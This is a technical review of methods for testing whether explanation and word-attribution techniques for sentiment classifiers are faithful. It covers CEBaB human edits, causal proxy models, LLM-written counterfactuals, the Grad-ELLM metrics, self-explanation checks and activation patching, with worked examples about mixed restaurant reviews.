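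A method that gives both versions of a review the same list of numbers should get an average cosine distance of 1.00, because the test includes every edit in both directions. If the method's distance for turning the complaint into praise is $1 - a$, its distance for the opposite edit is $1 + a$, and the average is 1 for any $a$.

ConceptSHAP computes a Shapley value for each of the four aspects. It scores a set of aspects by the model's output when the model's representation contains only the information along those aspects' directions, with a small network filling in the rest. Abraham and colleagues used the same directions as for TCAV, so ConceptSHAP also mixes praise with complaint. Both methods originally summarized a model's behaviour over a whole dataset, and Abraham and colleagues adapted them to explain single predictions. The results therefore don't show that the original versions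 fail at summarizing behaviour over a dataset. The researchers call for further analysis of why the two adapted methods did so badly.

The measures also favour some methods. The similar-review baseline and the true effect both subtract $f(x)$ from another output, so they can partly match even when the baseline is wrong. Suppose BERT assigns all its probability to four stars for the original review, two for the edited review and three for the sampled review. The true effect is −1 on four stars and +1 on two, and the estimate is −1 on four stars and +1 on three. Their cosine distance is only 0.5, although the sampled review's rating differs from the edited review's. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlink and colleagues, 2022) reports that even a randomly chosen training review has a cosine distance of 0.53 for BERT, better than the 0.60 for a similar one.

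L2 doesn't have this flaw, because $f(x)$ cancels when one difference is subtracted from the other. But it can give a low error to a method that predicts hardly any effect. On an LSTM, TCAV had a lower L2 error than the similar review (0.78 against 0.86), although its cosine distance of 1.02 shows that it did not capture the direction of the effect. These methods were poor estimators on all three measures, but their exact ranking depends on the measure.

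### How to test word scores on the same pairs

All the methods in this comparison explain aspects and not words. ConceptSHAP shares its formula with SHAP, but its failure is no evidence about SHAP scores for *rude* or *lobster*. The edited pairs could nonetheless provide a test. If $A$ is the set of words about an aspect, the word scores predict that removing the aspect will change the output by

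$$\hat\Delta_A = -\sum_{t \in A} \phi_t$$

An engineer would compute this sum separately for each of the five star ratings, keep the signs, and compare the resulting list with $f(x') - f(x)$ for the edit that removes the aspect. Scores for the predicted rating alone would not be enough, because a drop in the probability of four stars can mean a move to three stars or to five.

In the lobster review, the result of the test would depend on which words count as part of each aspect. *Excellent* describes both the lobster and the decor, so it stays in the text when the lobster is removed. *But* is removed along with the complaint about the rude waiter. Suppose that deleting this complaint raises a model's average rating by 0.9 stars, and the scores are −0.6 for *rude*, −0.1 for *waiter* and −0.2 for *but*. The scores predict the rise exactly if *but* counts as part of the complaint, and predict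 a rise of only 0.7 stars if it doesn't.

CEBaB doesn't mark which words express each opinion, so researchers would have to find them by comparing the two versions of a review, which would work when an editor changed a few words. Abraham and colleagues measured how much of the text each edit changed, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, and found one peak at about 0.28 and another at about 0.77. Many edited reviews near the second peak would share few words with the version they were compared to.

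Even correctly calculated scores can fail the test. In the earlier veto model, *friendly* has a Shapley value of +0.5 although deleting it has no effect, because the Shapley value includes half of its interaction with *loud*. Adding up single-word occlusion scores can count an effect twice, as with *waiters* and *friendly* in the model that needs both. Masking all the aspect's words together would avoid this, but the masked review would still not be fluent text like a person's edit. A mismatch could therefore come from the attribution method, the choice of words or the way of removing them. To separate these causes, researchers could also run the model on the review with the same words masked together and compare the result with both the scores and the human edit.

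The test would cover only part of the dataset. Each of the four aspects has three labels, so there are six possible changes per aspect and 24 in total. Eight of these remove an opinion, and word scores can predict their effect directly. Eight reverse an opinion, and the scores might predict the direction of the effect but not its size. The other eight add a new opinion, such as a complaint about noise in the lobster review, and no word in the original has a score that could predict the effect.

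### Integrated gradients on one mixed review

No known study runs this test with integrated gradients, LIME or SHAP. The closest is an example by Wu and colleagues, who computed integrated gradients for a mixed review that complains about loud music and tasteless decorations but praises the friendly waiters and delicious pasta.

Their main aim was to build a better explanation method, the causal proxy model. It starts as a copy of the model to be explained, $f$, and trains on two tasks. The proxy $P$ has to give the same output as $f$ on ordinary reviews. It also has to predict what $f$ would output for an edited review without reading the edit. For this, each aspect gets its own slice of the internal representation (192 numbers in the case of BERT). During training, the slice for service, say, comes from a different review $s$ that has the desired service label:

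$$\mathcal{L} = \text{CE}\big(f(x'),\; P_{H^C \leftarrow H^C_s}(x)\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, which measures the mismatch between two lists of probabilities, and $H^C \leftarrow H^C_s$ means that the slice for aspect $C$ comes from $s$. The swapped slice is the proxy's only information about the edit, so training pushes everything about service into that slice.

Trained on human edits, the proxy had an L2 error of 0.45 for BERT, compared with 0.74 for S-Learner, the best earlier method on that measure. The earlier methods had not used edits, but giving them to S-Learner lowered its error only to 0.73. When Wu and colleagues removed the training term with the swapped slices, the proxy's error rose to 0.79. A second version of the proxy has no slices and instead reads a special token describing the edit. Its error was also 0.45 with human edits, and 0.63 when it trained on pairs of similar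 real reviews instead.

The slices made a new kind of heat map possible. Wu and colleagues computed integrated gradients from an all-padding baseline, but let the gradient pass through only one aspect's slice at a time:

$$\left.\frac{\partial P(x)}{\partial x_j}\right|_{C} = \frac{\partial P(x)}{\partial H^C} \cdot \frac{\partial H^C}{\partial x_j}$$

The scores explain the model's support for a positive or very positive rating. All the models rated the review neutral. The proxy in the main example lacks one auxiliary training term, which the full version uses to learn to predict an aspect's label from its slice.

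| Slice | Original model | Proxy in the main example | Full proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiance | +0.03 | −0.24 | −0.61 |
| Food | +0.11 | +1.11 | −0.88 |
| Noise | +0.04 | −0.98 | −1.34 |
| Service | +0.26 | +1.16 | +1.75 |

In the main example, all four signs match what the diner wrote. *Loud* was the strongest negative word for the noise slice, and *friendly* and *waiter* were the strongest positive ones for the service slice. The original model's heat maps didn't separate the aspects, which is unsurprising because its training hadn't assigned those slices to them. *Delicious* also got credit for service, which Wu and colleagues describe as a mistake that could help with debugging.

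These heat maps are more plausible than the original model's, but Wu and colleagues did not compare the scores with the effect of editing the review. If good food raises the proxy's estimate of the service, the credit for *delicious* is faithful. Replacing *delicious* with *bland* and checking the service slice would test this. The full proxy's negative score for food is more puzzling, since the review's comments on the food are all positive. The score could reflect an error in the attribution or a real fault in the proxy, and an edit would help to decide which.

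The colours of individual words cannot replace such a test. Before displaying the scores, Wu and colleagues subtracted the average score of all the words for that slice and rescaled the results to between −1 and +1. A word with a positive score slightly below the average could therefore look negative. The heat maps also describe the proxy, so they describe the original model only as well as the proxy copies it.

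### Letting a language model write the edit

The similar-review baseline does poorly partly because a sampled review differs from the original in much more than one opinion. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, instead asked ChatGPT to edit the original review, changing one aspect and keeping the others fixed. They ran the sentiment model on both versions and used the difference between its outputs as the explanation. They also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller language model, on the human edits in CEBaB.

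As an alternative to generating text, Gat and colleagues trained a model to find the best match among existing reviews, which they report can be up to 1,000 times faster. The model learned to place a review close to edits of the same review with the desired label, and far from edits that changed the wrong aspect. The table gives L2 errors for BERT and the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open language model from 2023, using either one rewritten or matched review or the average over ten.

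| Source of the comparison text | BERT, one | BERT, ten | Llama 2, one | Llama 2, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 trained on human edits | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Trained matching | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| Similar review | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Random review with the new label | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.67 |

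Rewriting the review gave roughly half the error of the similar-review baseline. Averaging over ten texts reduced every method's error. The baseline's error fell most in absolute terms, which suggests that much of it was noise from irrelevant differences. T5's lead over ChatGPT may partly reflect the crowdworkers' habits, because T5 was trained on their edits and other edits from the same pool of workers were used as the correct answers.

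Rewriting is a strong alternative to word scores for measuring how much the complaint about the waiter lowered a rating. It needs no access to the sentiment model's weights, and it can test the effect of removing, reversing or adding an opinion. But it doesn't show which words caused the effect, and it relies on the language model to change only one opinion.

Gat and colleagues also propose a weaker requirement than getting every effect right. An explanation is order-faithful if it ranks the effects of two changes correctly on average:

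$$\mathbb{E}[S(C_1)] > \mathbb{E}[S(C_2)] \iff \text{CaCE}(C_1) > \text{CaCE}(C_2)$$

$S$ is the explanation's score for a change, and CaCE is the change's average effect on the model. An explanation is order-faithful if its scores rank changes in the same order as their effects, which suits word scores because their scale may not match that of the effects. Explanations based on approximate edits are provably always order-faithful, while any method using only observed data can provably fail after a small change in how the data arise, such as the addition of a hidden common cause. The proof for approximate edits relies on the model's expected output being the same for an approximate edit as for a true one. This condition would fail if a language model made every complaint harsher than a real diner would, so the proof doesn't guarantee that explanations based on ChatGPT's edits are order-faithful.

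An explanation can also rank aspects correctly but be far off on the size of their effects. When complaints are changed to praise, food has the largest average effect on both BERT's ratings and human ratings, followed by service, ambiance and noise. An explanation that reported the human figures would therefore rank all four aspects correctly but understate the effect of service on BERT's ratings by 0.44 stars.

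### Human edits as a standard

All these errors are measured against the human edits, and some of those edits are questionable. One pair in CEBaB consists of two edits of the same original review. The edit meant to criticize the ambiance reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and got one star. The edit meant to express no opinion on the ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and got five. Three of the five labellers found no opinion on the ambiance in the second text, so the pair counts as removing a complaint about the ambiance. A score for *hated* that correctly predicted the effect of deleting the word would look far too small compared with the four-star difference.

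Abraham and colleagues also collected 176 pairs of edits with the same original and the same goal. The majority ratings of the two edits usually differed by at most one star. That difference is less of a concern for averages over hundreds of reviews, but one star is about the average human effect for service, so for a single review the choice of editor could matter as much as the aspect. Even a perfect rewriting method would therefore have some error on this benchmark. Running the models on both edits in each pair would give an estimate of that error.

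Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIBERTy* that human edits are an imperfect proxy for the true effect, because nobody can observe what the same diner would have written after the same meal with a friendlier waiter. They also consider CEBaB's reviews too short and simple, and the relationships among its four aspects too simple, for testing explanations of current language models.

They solve this by generating the texts with a process they control completely. Their equations determine each concept from its causes and some random noise. A language model then turns the concepts into a text, using a template and a description of the writer. To make the counterfactual version, they change one concept and update any concepts that depend on it. They keep the noise, template and writer the same, and have the language model write the text again without random sampling. The second text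 is exactly what this artificial process would have produced if that concept had been different.

Toker and colleagues turn order-faithfulness into a score for individual predictions. For two changes to the same text, they subtract one change's real effect from the other's, then do the same with the explanation's estimates. The score is the share of output classes for which the two differences have the same sign. Suppose improving the service really raises the probability of five stars by 0.3 and improving the food raises it by 0.1. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.5, respectively, would have the right order for that class, although both are too high.

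They tested several kinds of explanation on five models. Matching did best overall when it used representations from a model fine-tuned on the same dataset, but there was still substantial room for improvement. Some large language models, including GPT-4o, responded very little to changes in demographic concepts, and they suggested that the developers' later training may be responsible.

The three datasets are about detecting diseases, screening CVs and predicting workplace violence, so these results are not direct evidence about mixed reviews. The objection to human edits also depends on the question. A human edit shows exactly how much that particular rewrite changes BERT's rating, and is approximate only as a measure of the effect better service would have had. Human edits may even be better for testing word scores, because an editor can leave most of the words in place, while a language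 model that rewrites the whole text may change wording unrelated to the aspect.

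## Large language models as the sentiment classifier

A large language model can classify the sentiment of a review when given the text and an instruction, so no classifier has to be trained. In *Grad-ELLM*, Huang and Chan (2026) told their models to respond with the single word "Positive" or "Negative". In this setup, a word score describes the word's influence on the generated answer instead of on a trained classifier's output.

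A large language model classifies a review by computing a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary and choosing one as its answer. Scoring words only by their effect on the logit of "Positive" can be misleading. Suppose *loud* raises the logit of "Positive" by 0.5, because it makes the text sound more like a review, and raises the logit of "Negative" by 2. Its score for "Positive" is +0.5, even though it makes "Positive" about 4.5 times less likely relative to "Negative". It is more useful to score words by their effect on the "Positive" logit minus the "Negative" logit, which gives *loud* a score of −1.5.

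The instruction is part of the input, so its words can also receive attribution. Hiding them could stop the model from giving a one-word answer, which would be a large effect unrelated to sentiment. If the model writes a reason before its answer, *loud* may affect the answer partly through the words in that reason.

Older attribution methods may work poorly on large language models. Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, argue that most of these methods suit encoders and rely on linear approximations, which miss much of how a model that writes one token at a time produces its output. According to *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Shapley values also become less precise when only the most likely token is visible, because a word's effect is then detected only if removing the word changes that token.

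No known study compares a language model's word scores with controlled edits to reviews that praise one aspect and criticize another. Researchers have instead hidden words in film reviews, asked models to list or rewrite the words behind their own answers, and restored internal activations in a model that classifies aspects. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current systems.

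### How Grad-ELLM scores a word

Grad-ELLM combines gradients with attention. In each layer of a language model, an attention block computes a list of numbers for every token so far, its value vector, and mixes these vectors into the representation at the position where the next token will appear. Grad-ELLM estimates how much token $i$ contributed to the logit $l_t$ of the token that the model generated:

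$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial l_t}{\partial o_t[c]}$$

Here $v_{ic}$ is entry $c$ of the token's value vector, $o_t$ is the mixture that the attention block outputs, and $\lambda_i$ measures the attention to token $i$. Huang and Chan combine the scores from a chosen number of layers.

The ReLU turns negative totals into zero, so it can hide the complaint in a mixed review. Suppose the vectors have two entries, with gradients of 2 and −1. If *friendly* has values of 1 and 0.5 and a $\lambda$ of 0.6, it scores 0.6 × (2 − 0.5) = 0.9. If *loud* has values of −0.5 and 1 and a $\lambda$ of 0.8, its total is 0.8 × (−1 − 1) = −1.6, which becomes 0. The heat map for "Positive" would leave *loud* blank, although its estimated effect on the logit was larger in size than that of *friendly*. An engineer would have to explain the logit of "Negative"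 as well to find the complaint.

Huang and Chan also replace the model's attention weights with the similarities behind them, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This gives credit to tokens that received little attention but resemble those that received a lot. Huang and Chan consider this helpful because such tokens probably contain similar information. But a second word of praise could then get a high score even if the model based its answer on the first.

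One of their own tests suggests that this is a real drawback. They deleted the highest-ranked tokens, 5% at a time, and measured how often the answer flipped, so a higher result is better. On Llama 3.1 8B, the actual attention weights did better than the rescaled ones on IMDb film reviews (0.252 against 0.215) and on SST2, a two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (0.338 against 0.325). On Mistral 7B, the two were about equal.

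### Masking words at random

Huang and Chan's main evidence comes from two measures that Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness. Both treat a word's score $s_i$, scaled to between 0 and 1, as a probability. For Soft-NS, it is the probability of keeping the word:

$$x'_i = e_i\,x_i, \qquad e_i \sim \text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

A word with a score of 0.7 keeps its embedding $x_i$ in 70% of the random copies and becomes a row of zeros in the rest. The effect of the masking is the Hellinger distance between the model's next-token probabilities before and after:

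$$D(X') = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\sqrt{\sum_k \big(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p'_k}\big)^2}$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the distance runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. Let $D(0)$ be the distance when every embedding is zero, and let $\bar X'$ be a copy that removes each word with probability $s_i$ instead of keeping it. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max\big(0,\,D(0)-D(X')\big)}{D(0)}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{D(\bar X')}{D(0)}$$

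Higher values are better on both Soft-NS and Soft-NC. Huang and Chan fault these metrics because the expected share of words kept, $\hat\pi = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i s_i$, is the average score. A method that generally gives higher scores therefore keeps more of the text for Soft-NS and removes more of it for Soft-NC. Either effect can raise the result even if the method is no better at identifying which words matter.

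Suppose a review consists of the five words "loud music but friendly waiters", and hiding each word moves the model's output by a fixed share of $D(0)$. A selective method gives most of its score to the two opinion words. A uniform method gives every word 0.6, so its scores give no information about the words' importance.

| Word | Share of $D(0)$ | Selective method | Uniform method | Uniform method, corrected |
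|---|---|---|---|---|
| *loud* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *music* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *but* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *friendly* | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| *waiters* | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Expected words kept | | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Expected Soft-NS | | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The selective method's result is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46. The uniform method's result is 0.60 because it keeps twice as many words. Soft-NC has the same expected values in this example, so the uniform method does better on both measures.

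The correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average matches a target share $\pi$:

$$\tilde s_i = s_i^{\alpha}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For $\pi = 0.3$, the selective method needs no change. The uniform method needs an $\alpha$ of about 2.36, which lowers each 0.6 to 0.3 and the method's result to 0.30. Both methods now keep 1.5 words on average, and the selective one scores higher. Huang and Chan call the corrected measures π-Soft-NS and π-Soft-NC.

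The example works because the effects add up. In a mixed review, the effects of *friendly* and *loud* can cancel. If the empty text got the same probabilities as the full review, $D(0)$ would be zero and both measures would be undefined. A small $D(0)$ can inflate Soft-NC. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Grad-ELLM's corrected Soft-NC on Llama was about 2.4, so hiding part of a text sometimes changed the output far more than hiding all of it.

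The correction doesn't help with signs either. A probability can't be negative, so the measures can't test whether *loud* counted for or against the answer. The distance also treats a shift from "Positive" to "Negative" the same as an equally large shift from "Positive" to an irrelevant word such as "The".

### How the ranking of methods changed

Huang and Chan compared Grad-ELLM with seven other attribution methods and random scores. They used 2,000 texts each from IMDb and SST2, along with three datasets unrelated to sentiment. For each text, they averaged 15 random maskings at each target share from 5% to 95%, then took the area under the resulting curve.

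These results are for Llama 3.1 8B on IMDb. Value zeroing hides one token at a time and measures the change in the model's internal representations. The original and corrected figures are on different scales, so only the order within each column is comparable.

| Method | Expected words kept, original | Soft-NS, original | Soft-NS, corrected | Soft-NC, original | Soft-NC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
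| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 0.590 | 0.013 | 0.437 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 | 0.551 | 0.005 | 0.412 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 0.585 | 0.005 | 0.410 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 | 0.574 | 0.006 | 0.404 |
| Gradient alone | 21 | 0.087 | 0.568 | 0.006 | 0.399 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 | 0.570 | 0.006 | 0.402 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 | 0.603 | 0.004 | 0.433 |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 0.592 | 0.004 | 0.420 |

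Random scores came second on the original Soft-NS because they kept the most words, but they fell to last after the correction. Attention and value zeroing rose from the bottom two places to the top two, and Grad-ELLM dropped from first to third. Grad-ELLM stayed first on Soft-NC, but its score went from more than double the next result to only slightly higher, at 0.437 against 0.433.

Huang and Chan emphasize that Grad-ELLM has the best average corrected Soft-NC on both models. For sentiment alone, the evidence is much weaker. On IMDb with Llama, random scores beat five methods, including integrated gradients. On SST2, random scores came second with Llama (0.312, against 0.315 for Grad-ELLM) and first with Mistral (0.466, against 0.431). On IMDb with Mistral, Grad-ELLM came sixth of nine. If BoolQ is excluded, attention, value zeroing and DeepLIFT all have higher averages than Grad-ELLM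 on Llama.

Two setup choices make the comparison less even. Huang and Chan used the number of layers for Grad-ELLM that worked best for each dataset and model, whereas most of the other methods ran with default settings. They also computed integrated gradients with only 16 steps, fewer than the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found necessary. Results were similar but not identical on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, where plain attention had the highest corrected Soft-NC on both sentiment datasets and Grad-ELLM was second.

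The methods outperformed random scores mainly when more than half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the model needs that much context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order. This is discouraging for short mixed reviews, where a useful explanation would have to pick out two or three words.

In one of Huang and Chan's examples, a negative IMDb review contains the phrase "very little positive". Grad-ELLM ranked the whole phrase in its top 10% of tokens, while the other methods tended to select *positive* or words near it. Huang and Chan prefer the full phrase because *positive* alone is misleading. Including the full phrase makes the explanation more plausible, but they didn't test whether replacing *little* with *much* changed the model's answer.

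### Asking the model which words mattered

A language model can also list the reasons for its classification, and an engineer can collect them without access to gradients or probabilities. But the model generates this list as text, and generating it doesn't guarantee that it matches the computation behind the classification.

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, devised a check that uses only the model's answers. They asked the model to list the most important words in a review, those without which nobody could determine the sentiment. A program replaced those words with a "redacted" marker, and the model classified the redacted review in a new session, with the options "positive", "negative", "neutral" and "unknown". The explanation passed if the model could no longer classify the review. In a variation, the model redacted the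 words itself.

Madsen and colleagues tested Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on IMDb reviews and three other tasks, using only texts the model had originally classified correctly. On sentiment, Mistral 7B was much better than the other models at listing important words, while Falcon 40B did best when the model hid the words itself. Llama 2 70B listed words faithfully on two of the other tasks but not on IMDb. Rewording the prompts made little difference to its results, so an unlucky phrasing probably doesn't explain its failure on IMDb. The researchers conclude that people shouldn't generally trust such explanations.

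The check can reject a correct explanation when a review is mixed. Suppose a model rates the restaurant sentence positive and correctly lists *friendly* as the deciding word. With *friendly* hidden, the complaint about the music remains, so the model will probably answer "negative" and the explanation will fail. To pass, the list must also include *loud*, which counted against the positive rating. The list doesn't show whether each word counted for or against the rating, so a reader couldn't tell which of the two supported it.

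Asking for numbers does not clearly solve this. Madsen and colleagues describe an earlier attempt by Shiyuan Huang and colleagues (2023), who asked ChatGPT to rate its confidence and the importance of each word in 100 film-review sentences. Neither set of numbers was well calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to choose a sentiment when words were missing.

### Asking the model to rewrite the review

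Another kind of self-explanation is a counterfactual, in which the model edits the review just enough to reverse its own answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each model classified a film review, edited it, and classified the edited version. The flip rate is the share of reviews for which the model's answer changed after the edit.

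They compared three ways of asking the model to edit a review. The direct prompt gave the model the review and its label. The second prompt kept the original classification in the same conversation. The third told the model to list the words it had based its answer on, then change only those words. The last two columns of the table show the share of edits that fell inside passages people had marked as evidence for the review's sentiment.

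| Model | Flip rate, direct | Flip rate, same conversation | Flip rate, words listed first | Edits in marked passages, direct | Edits in marked passages, words listed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 3.0% | 6.0% | 3.5% | 33.3% | 29.5% |
| Llama 8B | 79.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 35.9% | 46.2% |
| Llama 70B | 82.4% | 96.0% | 89.4% | 43.9% | 58.4% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.6% | 9.0% | 11.6% | 28.5% | 30.5% |
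| Qwen 7B | 64.8% | 75.4% | 80.9% | 33.1% | 41.3% |
| Qwen 32B | 92.0% | 93.5% | 82.4% | 42.5% | 60.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 94.0% | 84.9% | 82.9% | 54.3% | 59.8% |

Larger models were much more likely to reverse their own answers. Across sentiment classification and textual entailment, this flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are better at identifying what their decisions depend on.

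But a model could reverse its own answer without using any information about how it works. If it can write a clearly negative version of a positive review, almost any competent classifier, including the same model, will call the result negative. Madsen and colleagues similarly point out that a model could pass by imitating people well in both the classification and the rewriting. Giving one model's edits to another would help show whether the edits depend on information about the model itself or only on writing ability. If they reversed both models' answers equally often, the flip rate would mainly measure writing ability. Kalyvas and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

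On film reviews, listing the words first increased the edits' overlap with the human markings for nine of the ten models. Compared with the direct prompt, it raised the flip rate for six models and lowered it for four, including the two largest Qwen models. Qwen 32B's edits agreed more closely with the human markings, but its flip rate fell by almost ten points. Kalyvas and colleagues reasonably warn that the list may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the model's decision process.

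A counterfactual edit can reverse a model's answer without showing how each opinion in a mixed review affected it. If changing *friendly* to *rude* reverses a positive answer, the edit doesn't show whether *loud* had already lowered the rating. Measuring the effect of *loud* requires a separate edit to the opinion about the music, as in CEBaB.

### Following sentiment inside the model

Researchers can also intervene on a model's internal activations, the numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Model Editing for LLM-based Aspect-Based Sentiment Classification*, did this with Llama 2 7B after adapting it to the aspect task. They ran the model normally, then again with random noise added to all the word embeddings. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored the original activation $h_i^{(l)}$ for one token $i$ at one layer $l$.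 The indirect effect of that activation is the recovery in the probability of the correct answer:

$$\text{IE}_i^{(l)} = P_{\text{restored } h_i^{(l)}} - P_{\text{noisy}}$$

For example, if noise lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.7, the indirect effect is 0.4 out of a total of 0.6. The largest average effects over 400 samples were at the aspect words in the middle layers, and Li and colleagues singled out layers 10 to 15. They used only cases the model got right without noise and wrong with it.

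This result gives some support for crediting nouns such as *waiters*, since the model seems to gather information about the aspect at those positions. But an activation at *waiters* can contain information about other words, so its effect isn't an attribution to the noun itself. The noise also damaged every opinion in the sentence at once, so restoring an activation couldn't show whether the recovered information came from the opinion about the target or from one about another aspect. Li and colleagues didn't separately analyse sentences with conflicting opinions.

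Activation patching can make the contrast more precise. Researchers run a model on two texts that differ in a controlled way and copy activations from one run into the other. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) applies this method to positive and negative sentiment in language models. *For What Reason?* (2026) studies causation and antithesis by combining patching with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. One probe predicts a verb's sentiment, and another predicts the sentiment of the whole clause after accounting for negation. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention such as patching.

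For the restaurant sentence, the two texts would differ only in *loud* and *quiet*, and the question would be about the waiters. Suppose the probability of "Positive" is 0.6 with *loud* and 0.9 with *quiet*. If copying the middle-layer activation at *waiters* from the *quiet* run into the *loud* run raises the probability to 0.8, two thirds of the effect of the music can pass through that position. The activation can't carry information about *friendly*, because this kind of model reads from left to right and *friendly* comes later. Researchers could then check whether the score of *loud* was consistent with the full 0.3 effect of the edit, although a score measured against a masked word needn't equal it. They would have to repeat the test with other sentences and settings, since *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cautions that patching results depend on the pair of texts,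 the measure of behaviour and the size of the part replaced.
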